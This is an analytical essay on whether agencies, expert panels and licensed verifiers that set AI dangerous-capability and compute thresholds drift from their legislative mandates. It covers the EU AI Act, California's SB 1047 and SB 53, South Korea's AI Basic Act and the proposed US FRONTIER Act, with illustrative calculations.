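# Do expert bodies that set AI dangerous-capability thresholds drift from their mandates?

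## What is delegated and what counts as drift

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which legal duties or safeguards begin to apply to an AI model. One example is the ability to give someone material help in building a biological weapon. Several governments have tried to regulate the most advanced models, often called frontier models, separately from the rest, which requires a rule for telling the two groups apart. Legislatures seldom write the whole rule. They set a purpose and perhaps a number, and leave the rest to an agency, a scientific panel or a licensed private assessor. Lawyers call this delegation. A body's mandate is the task, purpose, criteria and limits it is given.

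Policy has drifted, loosely speaking, when it no longer matches the mandate and nobody has openly changed the mandate. The term "drift" covers several different processes, and people who accuse a regulator of drifting often disagree about what the regulator was supposed to do.

### What a law can fix and what it can leave open

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds a set value of some quantity. The choice of quantity usually matters more than the value.

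A dangerous-capability threshold is defined directly by what a model can do. One definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, covered models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Small changes in wording can greatly change how capable a model must be to cross such a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) compares the thresholds that AI companies had written for themselves by 2024. Anthropic's weapons threshold concerned help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, while one of Google DeepMind's concerned help to experts with a PhD or more. A model could cross one of these thresholds well before the other, so somebody has to decide whose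 misuse the law is meant to prevent.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), rather than on the model's abilities. The same executive order used 10^26 FLOP as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a better definition, and the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are highly capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that definitions built from nested proxies easily lose their connection to their original purpose. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, while a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test.

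Harm thresholds, by contrast, set how bad an outcome must be for the law to apply, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They don't specify which models could cause such an outcome or how likely it is. Raman and colleagues ask that any risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators, given the same resources, to reach the same verdict on a model. A threshold of 50 deaths meets that standard after a disaster, but applying it beforehand requires the evaluators to agree on a forecast.

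The evaluation standard sets which tests are used to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, how hard the testers must push the model, who runs the tests, and what result counts. It may be the most powerful of the four, because a weak test can fail to detect that a model has crossed even a strict threshold. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to be able to define the metrics themselves, instead of checking the ones a company has already picked. Bommasani and colleagues describe a precedent for this concern, an earlier AI rule in New York that let regulated organisations decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which resulted in widespread "null compliance".

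The usual argument for delegating these decisions to experts is that agencies can act faster and know more than legislators. A statute has to pass more veto points than a regulation, and an agency can build expertise in a narrow field that a legislator's office cannot. Even so, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that ordinary American rulemaking, with its public comment period, takes from several months to several years. Statutes, however, have more democratic legitimacy than regulations and are harder to overturn in court. Many regimes therefore use both, with a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in the regulation, where it is easier to revise.

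On this reasoning, it makes sense for a legislature to set the harm figure itself and delegate the evaluation standard, since computer scientists have no special authority on how many deaths should trigger a law. Capability and compute thresholds are harder to assign. Choosing a FLOP threshold seems like a technical question, but it also determines which companies the law regulates.

A body that receives any of this will have to write criteria that the law requires or implies but does not state. This gap-filling is not by itself a sign of drift, because the legislature left gaps that someone had to fill.

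### Four kinds of drift, and two things that resemble it

The oldest worry is that the body will follow its own preferences. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, like that of an owner who hires a manager and cannot watch everything the manager does. The agent is the agency, and the principal is the coalition that enacted the law, including the president who signed it. Bureaucratic drift occurs when policy moves away from that coalition's bargain because the agency has aims of its own. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rulemaking, notes that lawmakers benefit from bureaucratic expertise, but that when they grant agencies authority, the agencies can adopt policies the lawmakers did not want. A panel of biosecurity specialists, for example, may drift simply because it cares more about biological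 risk than the median legislator did.

The principal in this account is the coalition that passed the law, which may no longer be in power. Later politicians can change policy without changing the statute by appointing a new chair, restricting the budget or pressuring the staff. This is called coalitional drift, and it means that an agency can drift by obeying the elected government of the day. The pressure can also start before an election, since McCubbins and colleagues note that every member of the original coalition has an incentive to pull the agency towards their own preference once the deal is done. Insulating the agency from politicians helps limit coalitional drift, but it leaves more room for bureaucratic drift.

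Policy drift needs no misbehaviour by anybody. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use the term for a substantial change in a policy's effects that occurs without any change in the formal rules or their interpretation, because the surroundings changed. Their standard example is a minimum wage with no link to inflation. The number stays put and buys less every year. They separate this from conversion, where officials reinterpret an existing rule to serve new ends, and from layering, where a new policy goes on top of an old one and alters how it works. Policy drift can still be deliberate in one sense, since whoever gains from an outdated rule has good reason to block the update. Legislators who see the danger coming often write in an automatic adjustment, such as indexing to inflation. (The vocabulary is a trap here. McCubbins and colleagues write "policy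 drift" when they mean an agency's own departures from the bargain, which is bureaucratic drift in the terms used above.)

Capture means steering a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates. Spiller and Ferejohn (1992), in *The Economics and Politics of Administrative Law and Procedures*, trace the theory to Mancur Olson and George Stigler, who argued that small, well-organised groups bend public policy to their own benefit at the expense of large, diffuse ones. The theory has had substantial empirical support, but Spiller and Ferejohn note that it had trouble explaining why the United States moved away from regulating single industries such as airlines and trucking, and towards environmental and safety rules whose benefits are spread across nearly everyone. Tighter rules do not prove that a regulator is independent. Spiller and Ferejohn also relay Daniel Farber's argument that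 large textile or chemical firms may support environmental standards that fall harder on their smaller competitors.

Outsiders can mistake two kinds of change for drift. The first is learning, in which a body finds out something new about the world and revises its criteria to serve the same purpose better. Legislatures delegate partly so that this can happen. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers provide for updating the values of AI thresholds and for replacing the metrics altogether. The abstract of a paper in Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* presents delegation as the critical mechanism by which governments cope with fixed laws in a changing world. If that is right, an expert body that never changes its threshold may be failing its mandate.

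The other is mandate change, in which those entitled to rewrite the task do so openly. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, including its definitions, on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had not drifted, because the president had withdrawn its instructions.

### A test for drift

A claim of drift needs a baseline, a measurement and a cause.

Drift can be measured against at least three baselines. The first is the text of the law, meaning what its words require. The second is its purpose, meaning the harm it exists to prevent. The third is the result legislators expected, such as how many companies the law would cover and at what cost. The text is the easiest to check but often the least informative, because legislatures tend to delegate in vague words.

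Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, suggest that on some points there may never have been a bargain to depart from. They imagine two factions drafting a clean air law. One insists on unqualified protection of the nation's air, the other would allow some degradation in pristine areas, and neither can accept the other's wording alone. Even if a compromise exists, the factions may prefer to put both provisions in the bill, knowing that they conflict, or to leave the matter out. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to preferring a 50-50 chance of $100 to a certain $50, because each side would rather gamble on whoever later interprets the law. When the law is silent, they argue, the coalition intended the gap. An AI law with provisions both to prevent catastrophic misuse and to avoid burdening innovation could easily be such a case, and a regulator that leaned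 either way would then be following one provision while departing from the other.

They have a related objection to reading a law's purpose generously. Legislators vote on packages, so one faction may have accepted a section it disliked to get a section it wanted. Stretching the disliked section to cover new situations makes that faction concede more than it agreed to. A body that says it is only following the law's purpose may be following a purpose that part of the winning majority would never have voted for.

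Measuring drift is more straightforward, provided one looks at which models and developers the rule covers and what it requires of them. The numerical threshold is a poor guide, because coverage can change completely while the number stays the same, and a body can change the number to keep coverage steady.

The cause of a revision is the hardest part to establish, since learning, capture and pressure from a minister can all produce the same change. The useful evidence is mostly circumstantial: whether new data came before the change, what reasons the body published at the time, who had been asking for it, and whether the body has ever moved its threshold in a direction its critics or funders disliked. No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, but without any of it a critic has shown only that the threshold moved.

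### A worked example

Suppose a law tells a body to cover "models at the frontier", and the body begins with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that training methods improve, so that each year developers need only a third of the compute to reach a given capability. The rate is illustrative. After three years the capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

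If the body keeps its threshold, it misses every new model trained on between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, although these are at least as capable as the models that first triggered the law. This is pure policy drift. If the body lowers the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, it catches all of these models, but the leading developers have also advanced over the three years, so many of them are far behind the frontier.

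How far behind they are depends on what "frontier" means. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This example takes that to mean a model at least as good as the best one twelve months earlier. It also assumes, again purely for illustration, that the largest training run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold each year. After two years, the largest run uses 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A year later, matching that model takes a third as much compute, or about 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP. By then, the threshold that tracks the frontier has risen more than fivefold and the threshold that tracks the original capability has fallen by a factor of 27, so two thresholds that started at the same number are 144 times apart.

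The three baselines differ on which of the body's possible next steps would count as drift. In the table, the law's purpose is to control any model as dangerous as those it first covered, and the legislature expected to regulate only a handful of the largest developers.

| Threshold after three years | Text: "at the frontier" | Purpose: equally dangerous models | Expected result: a few large developers |
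|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^26 | Too wide: includes models more than a year behind | Too narrow: misses models as capable as the first ones covered | Probably too wide, as 10^26 becomes an ordinary budget |
| Lower to 3.7 × 10^24 | Far too wide | Faithful | Far too wide |
| Raise to 5.3 × 10^26 | Faithful | Far too narrow | Roughly as expected |

No option passes on all three. Leaving the number unchanged does worst in this example, even though it looks modest and law-abiding.

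Better drafting could have removed some of the trouble. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, that had a 10^26 threshold but also covered any model trained on enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model "in 2024". That wording tied the text to a fixed level of capability, in line with its purpose, so a body that lowered its number from year to year would be carrying out its instructions. Someone would still have to estimate how much compute matches 2024 performance in any later year, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a developer could challenge an agency's updated figure in court unless the statute explicitly authorised the agency to make that estimate.

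## The laws: what legislatures hand over and what they keep

California's frontier AI law lets a state department recommend a new threshold but not adopt one. EU law lets the European Commission raise or lower its threshold. A bill before the US Congress would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but never lower it. These arrangements partly determine what kind of drift can occur. A body that can't change a threshold can't drift by moving it, but a threshold that nobody changes is exposed to policy drift as the technology changes.

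### Laws in force

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That can't be measured directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

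The Act's expert body has little power of its own. Under Article 68, the Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on classification and help develop evaluation methods. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert doesn't classify the model, so if the panel's members came to care about some risks more than the legislature did, they would still have to persuade the Commission before their views bound any developer.

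The Commission also has the power to change the threshold. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, official consolidated text), it "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can supplement the benchmarks and indicators in the same way. Article 51 sets no date by which the Commission must check whether a change is necessary. Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the power altogether.

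The requirement that thresholds reflect the state of the art can justify either raising or lowering them. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements as one reason to update the thresholds, and these favour a lower number. However, high-impact capabilities are defined by reference to the most advanced models, which favours a higher number as the frontier advances. The Commission can at least act on whichever argument it finds stronger, and it can use designation to cover a worrying model trained on little compute without changing the general rule.

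The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text from the AI Act Service Desk marks no change to Article 51. The Omnibus's recitals describe a new power for the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where other EU product laws already give equivalent protection, so long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. This condition limits the delegated power according to how its use affects safety, whereas a rule that a number may only go up limits only the direction of change.

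California came close to giving an agency a similar power over its threshold. The final version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute figure every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm, comparable federal thresholds, and comments from interested parties. It could have raised or lowered the compute figure, but the $100 million test would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. Lowering the compute figure would therefore not have brought in dangerous models that cost less than that to train.

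Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. His objection was to what the legislature had chosen to measure, so annual updates to the compute figure would not have addressed it.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the 10^26 figure and imposes its stricter duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Department of Technology must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The stated aim is for the law to apply to models "at the frontier", so steady progress tends to push the figure up. The department must also prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers work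 out before training whether the law will apply, which favours compute over capability tests.

The department's recommendations have no legal effect unless the legislature acts on them, so the department can't cause bureaucratic drift by changing the threshold, though it could influence legislators through what it recommends. Policy drift is the more obvious danger, because each update needs a new statute.

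SB 53 lets companies set their own dangerous-capability thresholds. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A state department advises on who must write a framework but has no role in choosing the thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the 10^26 figure and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and the California and New York laws. An audit requirement can shift power over the evaluation standard even if the compute threshold stays the same, because someone has to decide what the auditor checks and what counts as passing.

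South Korea delegated the choice of threshold from the start. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute reaches a level that a presidential decree sets. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP, and the government can raise or lower that figure without a vote in the National Assembly. The Act's safety article gives no criteria for choosing the figure, so anyone claiming that the government had drifted from its mandate in setting it would have to argue from the law's general purposes.

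### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI statute of this kind. The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) traces the bill to a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors split into separate bills.

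The bill divides developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model on more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an annual compliance audit. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Only this tier must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses whether the developer's safety measures are good enough.

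Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after the usual public notice and comment. Nothing in the section allows a decrease. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, determine "whether an increase is warranted", and publish the determination with reasons. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after final publication and applies only to later obligations.

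The criteria are broader than the power. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to leave out those whose activities don't. The bill also requires attention to algorithmic and hardware efficiency, development costs, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar figures. Algorithmic efficiency is often a reason to lower the compute figure. At the illustrative rate used earlier, where the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with

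10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the Under Secretary concluded at the first review that catastrophic risk now began at this level, they would have no power to set the threshold there.

Falling costs cause the same problem for the spending thresholds. If the cost of developing a dangerous model falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, a company may develop one without ever entering the tier that has to hire an IVO. The revenue test makes this worse, because revenue partly reflects a company's ability to pay for an assessment but reflects very little about what its models can do. A well-funded start-up could spend $20 billion on AI and still avoid the top tier because it had earned only $4 billion.

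Section 3(f) can be read coherently if the criteria apply only when the Under Secretary is considering an increase, and limit how large it can be. Every listed factor is then relevant, and evidence of efficiency gains is a reason to leave the threshold alone, though never to lower it. But the Under Secretary is instructed both to cover dangerous models and to exclude harmless ones, and on this reading can only do the latter, by raising the threshold. Only Congress can fix a threshold that misses dangerous models.

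The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the power as one to increase the thresholds, "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". A higher threshold can't cover any developer that the old one missed. At best, it keeps the dangerous developers covered while releasing others.

A mistaken increase is also harder to reverse than to make. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 and then learned that models trained on 3 × 10^26 can help build biological weapons, a new rule setting the threshold at 3 × 10^26 would be a decrease. The Under Secretary might argue that repealing the earlier rule only restores the figure in the statute, but the bill leaves unclear whether that would count as a decrease. A cautious official would therefore need more evidence for an increase than if the bill also let officials lower the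 threshold to correct an error.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained on less compute than the threshold isn't a frontier model under the bill, so it is exempt from these orders as well as from the paperwork. The EU's designation power exists for roughly this situation, but the bill's threshold provisions contain no equivalent.

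There is still a respectable argument for the one-way power. Lowering a threshold imposes duties on companies that Congress did not choose to regulate, while raising one only relieves companies of duties. A legislator worried about an agency expanding its own reach might reasonably want Congress to vote again before the law covers smaller developers. Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow", which fits this view. The restriction blocks bureaucratic drift towards wider coverage but allows drift towards narrower coverage, whether the cause is a captured regulator or a new administration that dislikes the law.

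The bill also sets some numbers that can be neither raised nor lowered. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Section 3(f) doesn't cover these figures. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the definition would gradually cover smaller disasters without anyone deciding that it should.

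### Acceptable mitigation and the work left to IVOs

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act has large developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary writes minimum requirements for the frameworks containing these thresholds and must review those requirements every year. An IVO then assesses whether very large developers' frameworks and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

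The bill defines this phrase by comparing benefits with risks. Mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that the anticipated benefits of a model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. If one reads "outweigh" as a comparison of expected values, a model passes when

(probability of each benefit × its size, summed) > (probability of each catastrophe × its size, summed).

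Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second model with the same dangerous capability, safeguards and pandemic risk, but expected benefits of only $5 billion, would fail. The definition therefore sets no fixed level of acceptable danger and allows more catastrophic risk from a more useful model.

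The test also compares totals, without measuring the value of each additional safeguard. A $1 million safeguard that halved the first model's pandemic risk would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. But the model passes without it, so the definition alone gives the IVO no grounds to demand it. A regulation could still provide those grounds, since the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

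Some weighing of benefits against risks is hard to avoid. A rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk could block models that speed up drug discovery or find security flaws before attackers do. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk usually stands to gain from the drug, while the victims of an engineered pandemic may never have used the model. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, whether they include a developer's profits, or how to compare deaths with economic gains. It also gives no method for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. The same model could pass or fail depending on how these questions are answered.

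The IVOs would do much of this gap-filling. To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level. The Under Secretary can also form expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licensing. The bill requires minimum standards for assessments, but it doesn't require IVOs to use the same test, so two IVOs could follow their approved plans and still disagree about the same model. Raman and colleagues wanted specific thresholds to prevent such disagreements.

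Each very large developer chooses its own IVO from the licensed ones, so an IVO that demands too much may lose customers. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and reporting of funding sources. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless the IVO identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report problems they might otherwise overlook, and perhaps also to report doubtful ones to protect themselves.

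The Under Secretary must also revoke a licence when technological change has made an IVO's methods obsolete. This addresses policy drift better than the bill's provisions for its compute threshold, which stays in place even when it is outdated. However, the government needs staff who understand current methods well enough to notice when an IVO's are obsolete.

The new office might not have such staff. Under the June draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing unit in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives this job to the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft also authorised $100 million a year for three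 years and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill has little more than a definition of the new position. An office without its own evaluators would struggle to reject a method that the applicant understood much better.

### The November revision

On November 19, 2026, shortly after Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the revision would expand safety-incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

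The published accounts mention no change to the Under Secretary's power over thresholds or to the definition of acceptable mitigation, but they do describe a change to the preemption of state law that could affect what the threshold power does in practice. The July bill barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the outline replaces this bar with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

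A federal floor could limit the effect of the one-way power. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, a state might still be able to regulate developers between 10^26 and 10^27, depending on whether its law counts as more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that. A state law might cover more developers but require less of each, and whoever compared it with the federal law would have to judge which difference matters more.

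The revision could also change what later counts as drift. The July text was a compromise between a Republican and a Democrat, and the limit on lowering thresholds may have been one of the concessions. A revised bill that passed mainly with Democratic votes would reflect a different compromise, so statements about the July text would be poor evidence of what the revised bill's supporters expected.

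### The provisions compared

The table separates the power to change a threshold from the power to classify a single model or choose an assessment method. The first four rows describe laws in force.

| Provision | Who decides | Binding? | Direction | Criteria | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yes | Either | Reflect the state of the art | When necessary, with no fixed interval in Article 51 |
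| EU AI Act: designation of one model | Commission, on its own initiative or after a panel alert | Yes, though the alert itself is not | Can add models below the compute threshold | Annex XIII, including capabilities, size and reach | Case by case |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after a recommendation from the Department of Technology | Recommendation is not | Either | Models at the frontier; simple and verifiable definitions | Yearly, first by January 1, 2027 |
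| South Korea AI Basic Act | Government, by presidential decree | Yes | Either | None for the number in the safety article | None in the safety article |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with approval from an expert board | Would have been | Either for compute; cost test fixed apart from inflation | Compute used by models likely to cause critical harm, federal thresholds, public input | Yearly from 2027 |
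| FRONTIER Act: coverage thresholds (bill of July 2026) | Under Secretary | Would be | Up only | Cover those who present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest | At least every two years |
| FRONTIER Act: assessment methods (bill of July 2026) | IVO proposes, Under Secretary approves | Would be, as part of the licence | Either | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | IVO's own updating plan; obsolete methods cost it the licence |

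Experts have little direct control over the numerical thresholds. Scientists advise on them in the EU, a technology department advises in California, and the government sets them by decree in South Korea. SB 1047 would have given an expert board a binding vote, but it never became law. Under the FRONTIER Act, private experts would have more influence over how to assess a model than over which developers face assessment. Anyone studying drift in these regimes therefore has to examine the Commission or the relevant minister at least as closely as the scientists.

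### How tightly to delegate

One argument for keeping a threshold in the statute is that voters can remove legislators who choose badly, which matters because the threshold determines which companies bear the burden of complying. A fixed number also lets developers plan long training projects. Changing it takes a public vote, so lobbyists have fewer chances to influence it quietly. Anthropic's draft bill fixes the threshold in statute.

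The weakness of this approach is that legislatures are slow, and the FRONTIER Act is an example. Saxena reports that 11 bills carrying most of the original package cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The safety bill was still waiting for a hearing, which he hoped would take place in November. If a new training method made dangerous models ten times cheaper, Congress would have to go through this process to correct a one-way or fixed threshold.

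Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, argues for looser delegation. It says that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so lawmakers should set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods. The government should be able to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving the testing method out of the statute, but also wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

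This is persuasive for testing methods. A benchmark written into a 2026 statute could be useless by 2028, and an IVO can replace it without taking over the decision about whom to regulate. Competition is a less reassuring check on the IVOs themselves. In ordinary product testing, a bad laboratory approves many products that fail, and customers or regulators soon learn to distrust it. A catastrophic AI failure, by contrast, might happen once in decades, or never. A lax IVO could therefore look as successful as a careful one for years, and developers would have reason to prefer it if it was cheaper and quicker.

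Legislatures also choose which agency gets the job. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give reviews to a security agency. Such an agency may know more about weapons and hostile states than a commerce department does, and it can handle classified evidence. But its staff may also pay more attention to the threats they already work on than to others, such as an accident inside a company. Secrecy would make that harder to detect, because outsiders need published reasons to tell whether an agency changed its approach because it learned something or because it drifted from its mandate.

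Legislatures have options between setting a fixed number and giving the expert body full discretion, which makes my sense of the trade-off harder to state.

A legislature that fears that an agency will expand its reach could let it lower a threshold temporarily. The old number would return after two years unless lawmakers adopted the new one. Congress can't simply copy the EU's system of objections, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't cancel an agency's decision on its own. An expiry date avoids that problem, and would let the Under Secretary respond to a dangerous model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP while Congress decides whether developers of that size should stay under the law.

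## Agency documents: criteria written where the law is silent

The EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties to models with "high-impact capabilities". A developer can't test a model directly against the Act's definition of that phrase, because the definition doesn't specify which models count as the most advanced, which abilities to compare, or how close a model has to come. Since 2024, officials and outside experts have been filling these gaps in documents that no parliament votes on.

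### Tracing "high-impact capabilities"

The table follows the phrase from the statute to a test score.

| Step | Choice | Made by | Did the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Parliament and Council | It is the Act's own text |
| Presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Parliament and Council | It is the Act's own text |
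| Counting rules | Which computation goes into the total | Commission, in guidelines | It required a total but left most of the rules open |
| Rebuttal | What evidence frees a model above 10^25 FLOP | Commission, in guidelines | It gave developers the right to object but described the evidence only as "sufficiently substantiated" |
| Benchmark score | A weighted score compared with that of a reference model | Three outside experts, as a proposal | It mentions benchmarks but names none |

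A compute total depends on what developers count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several questions that any compute threshold raises, such as whether synthetic training data or failed experiments should count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer both. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If they generate 100 samples and train on ten, all 100 count. They can leave out failed experiments. When they train a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, they can also leave out the compute used to train the parent.

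This last exclusion fits badly with the Commission's general rule that developers should count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. Suppose a parent model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a separate model distilled from it took 5 × 10^24. The presumption doesn't apply to the distilled model, but it would if the Commission counted the parent's training, which would bring the total to 3.5 × 10^25. There are practical reasons for the exclusion, since a developer may not know how much compute went into someone else's parent model, but it changes which models the law covers, just as moving the 10^25 threshold would.

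The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. A developer that honestly estimates 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.25 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and sometimes before training is complete. At the same time, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one whose model used 10^26. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, this procedure was new in the final guidelines, so the public couldn't comment on a draft of it during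 the consultation.

The guidelines' most consequential choice may be to treat high-impact capabilities as a level that rises as the best models improve. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore leave the systemic-risk group because its rivals had become more capable, even though it was no safer. The Act's wording supports a rising level, since "most advanced" is a comparison. The Commission also infers that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. That inference is harder to reconcile with the Act's aim of a high level of protection for health and safety.

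The Commission can still designate individual models below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, qualifies because it could help with certain stages of creating a biological threat. ESM3 took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. Comparing it with the best chatbots on general tests could miss that ability.

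*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument for narrower coverage, under which a model is classified only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission accepts that a highly capable model may, exceptionally, present no such risk, but it does not accept a developer's safeguards as the reason, because a model that needs safeguards still presents a risk.

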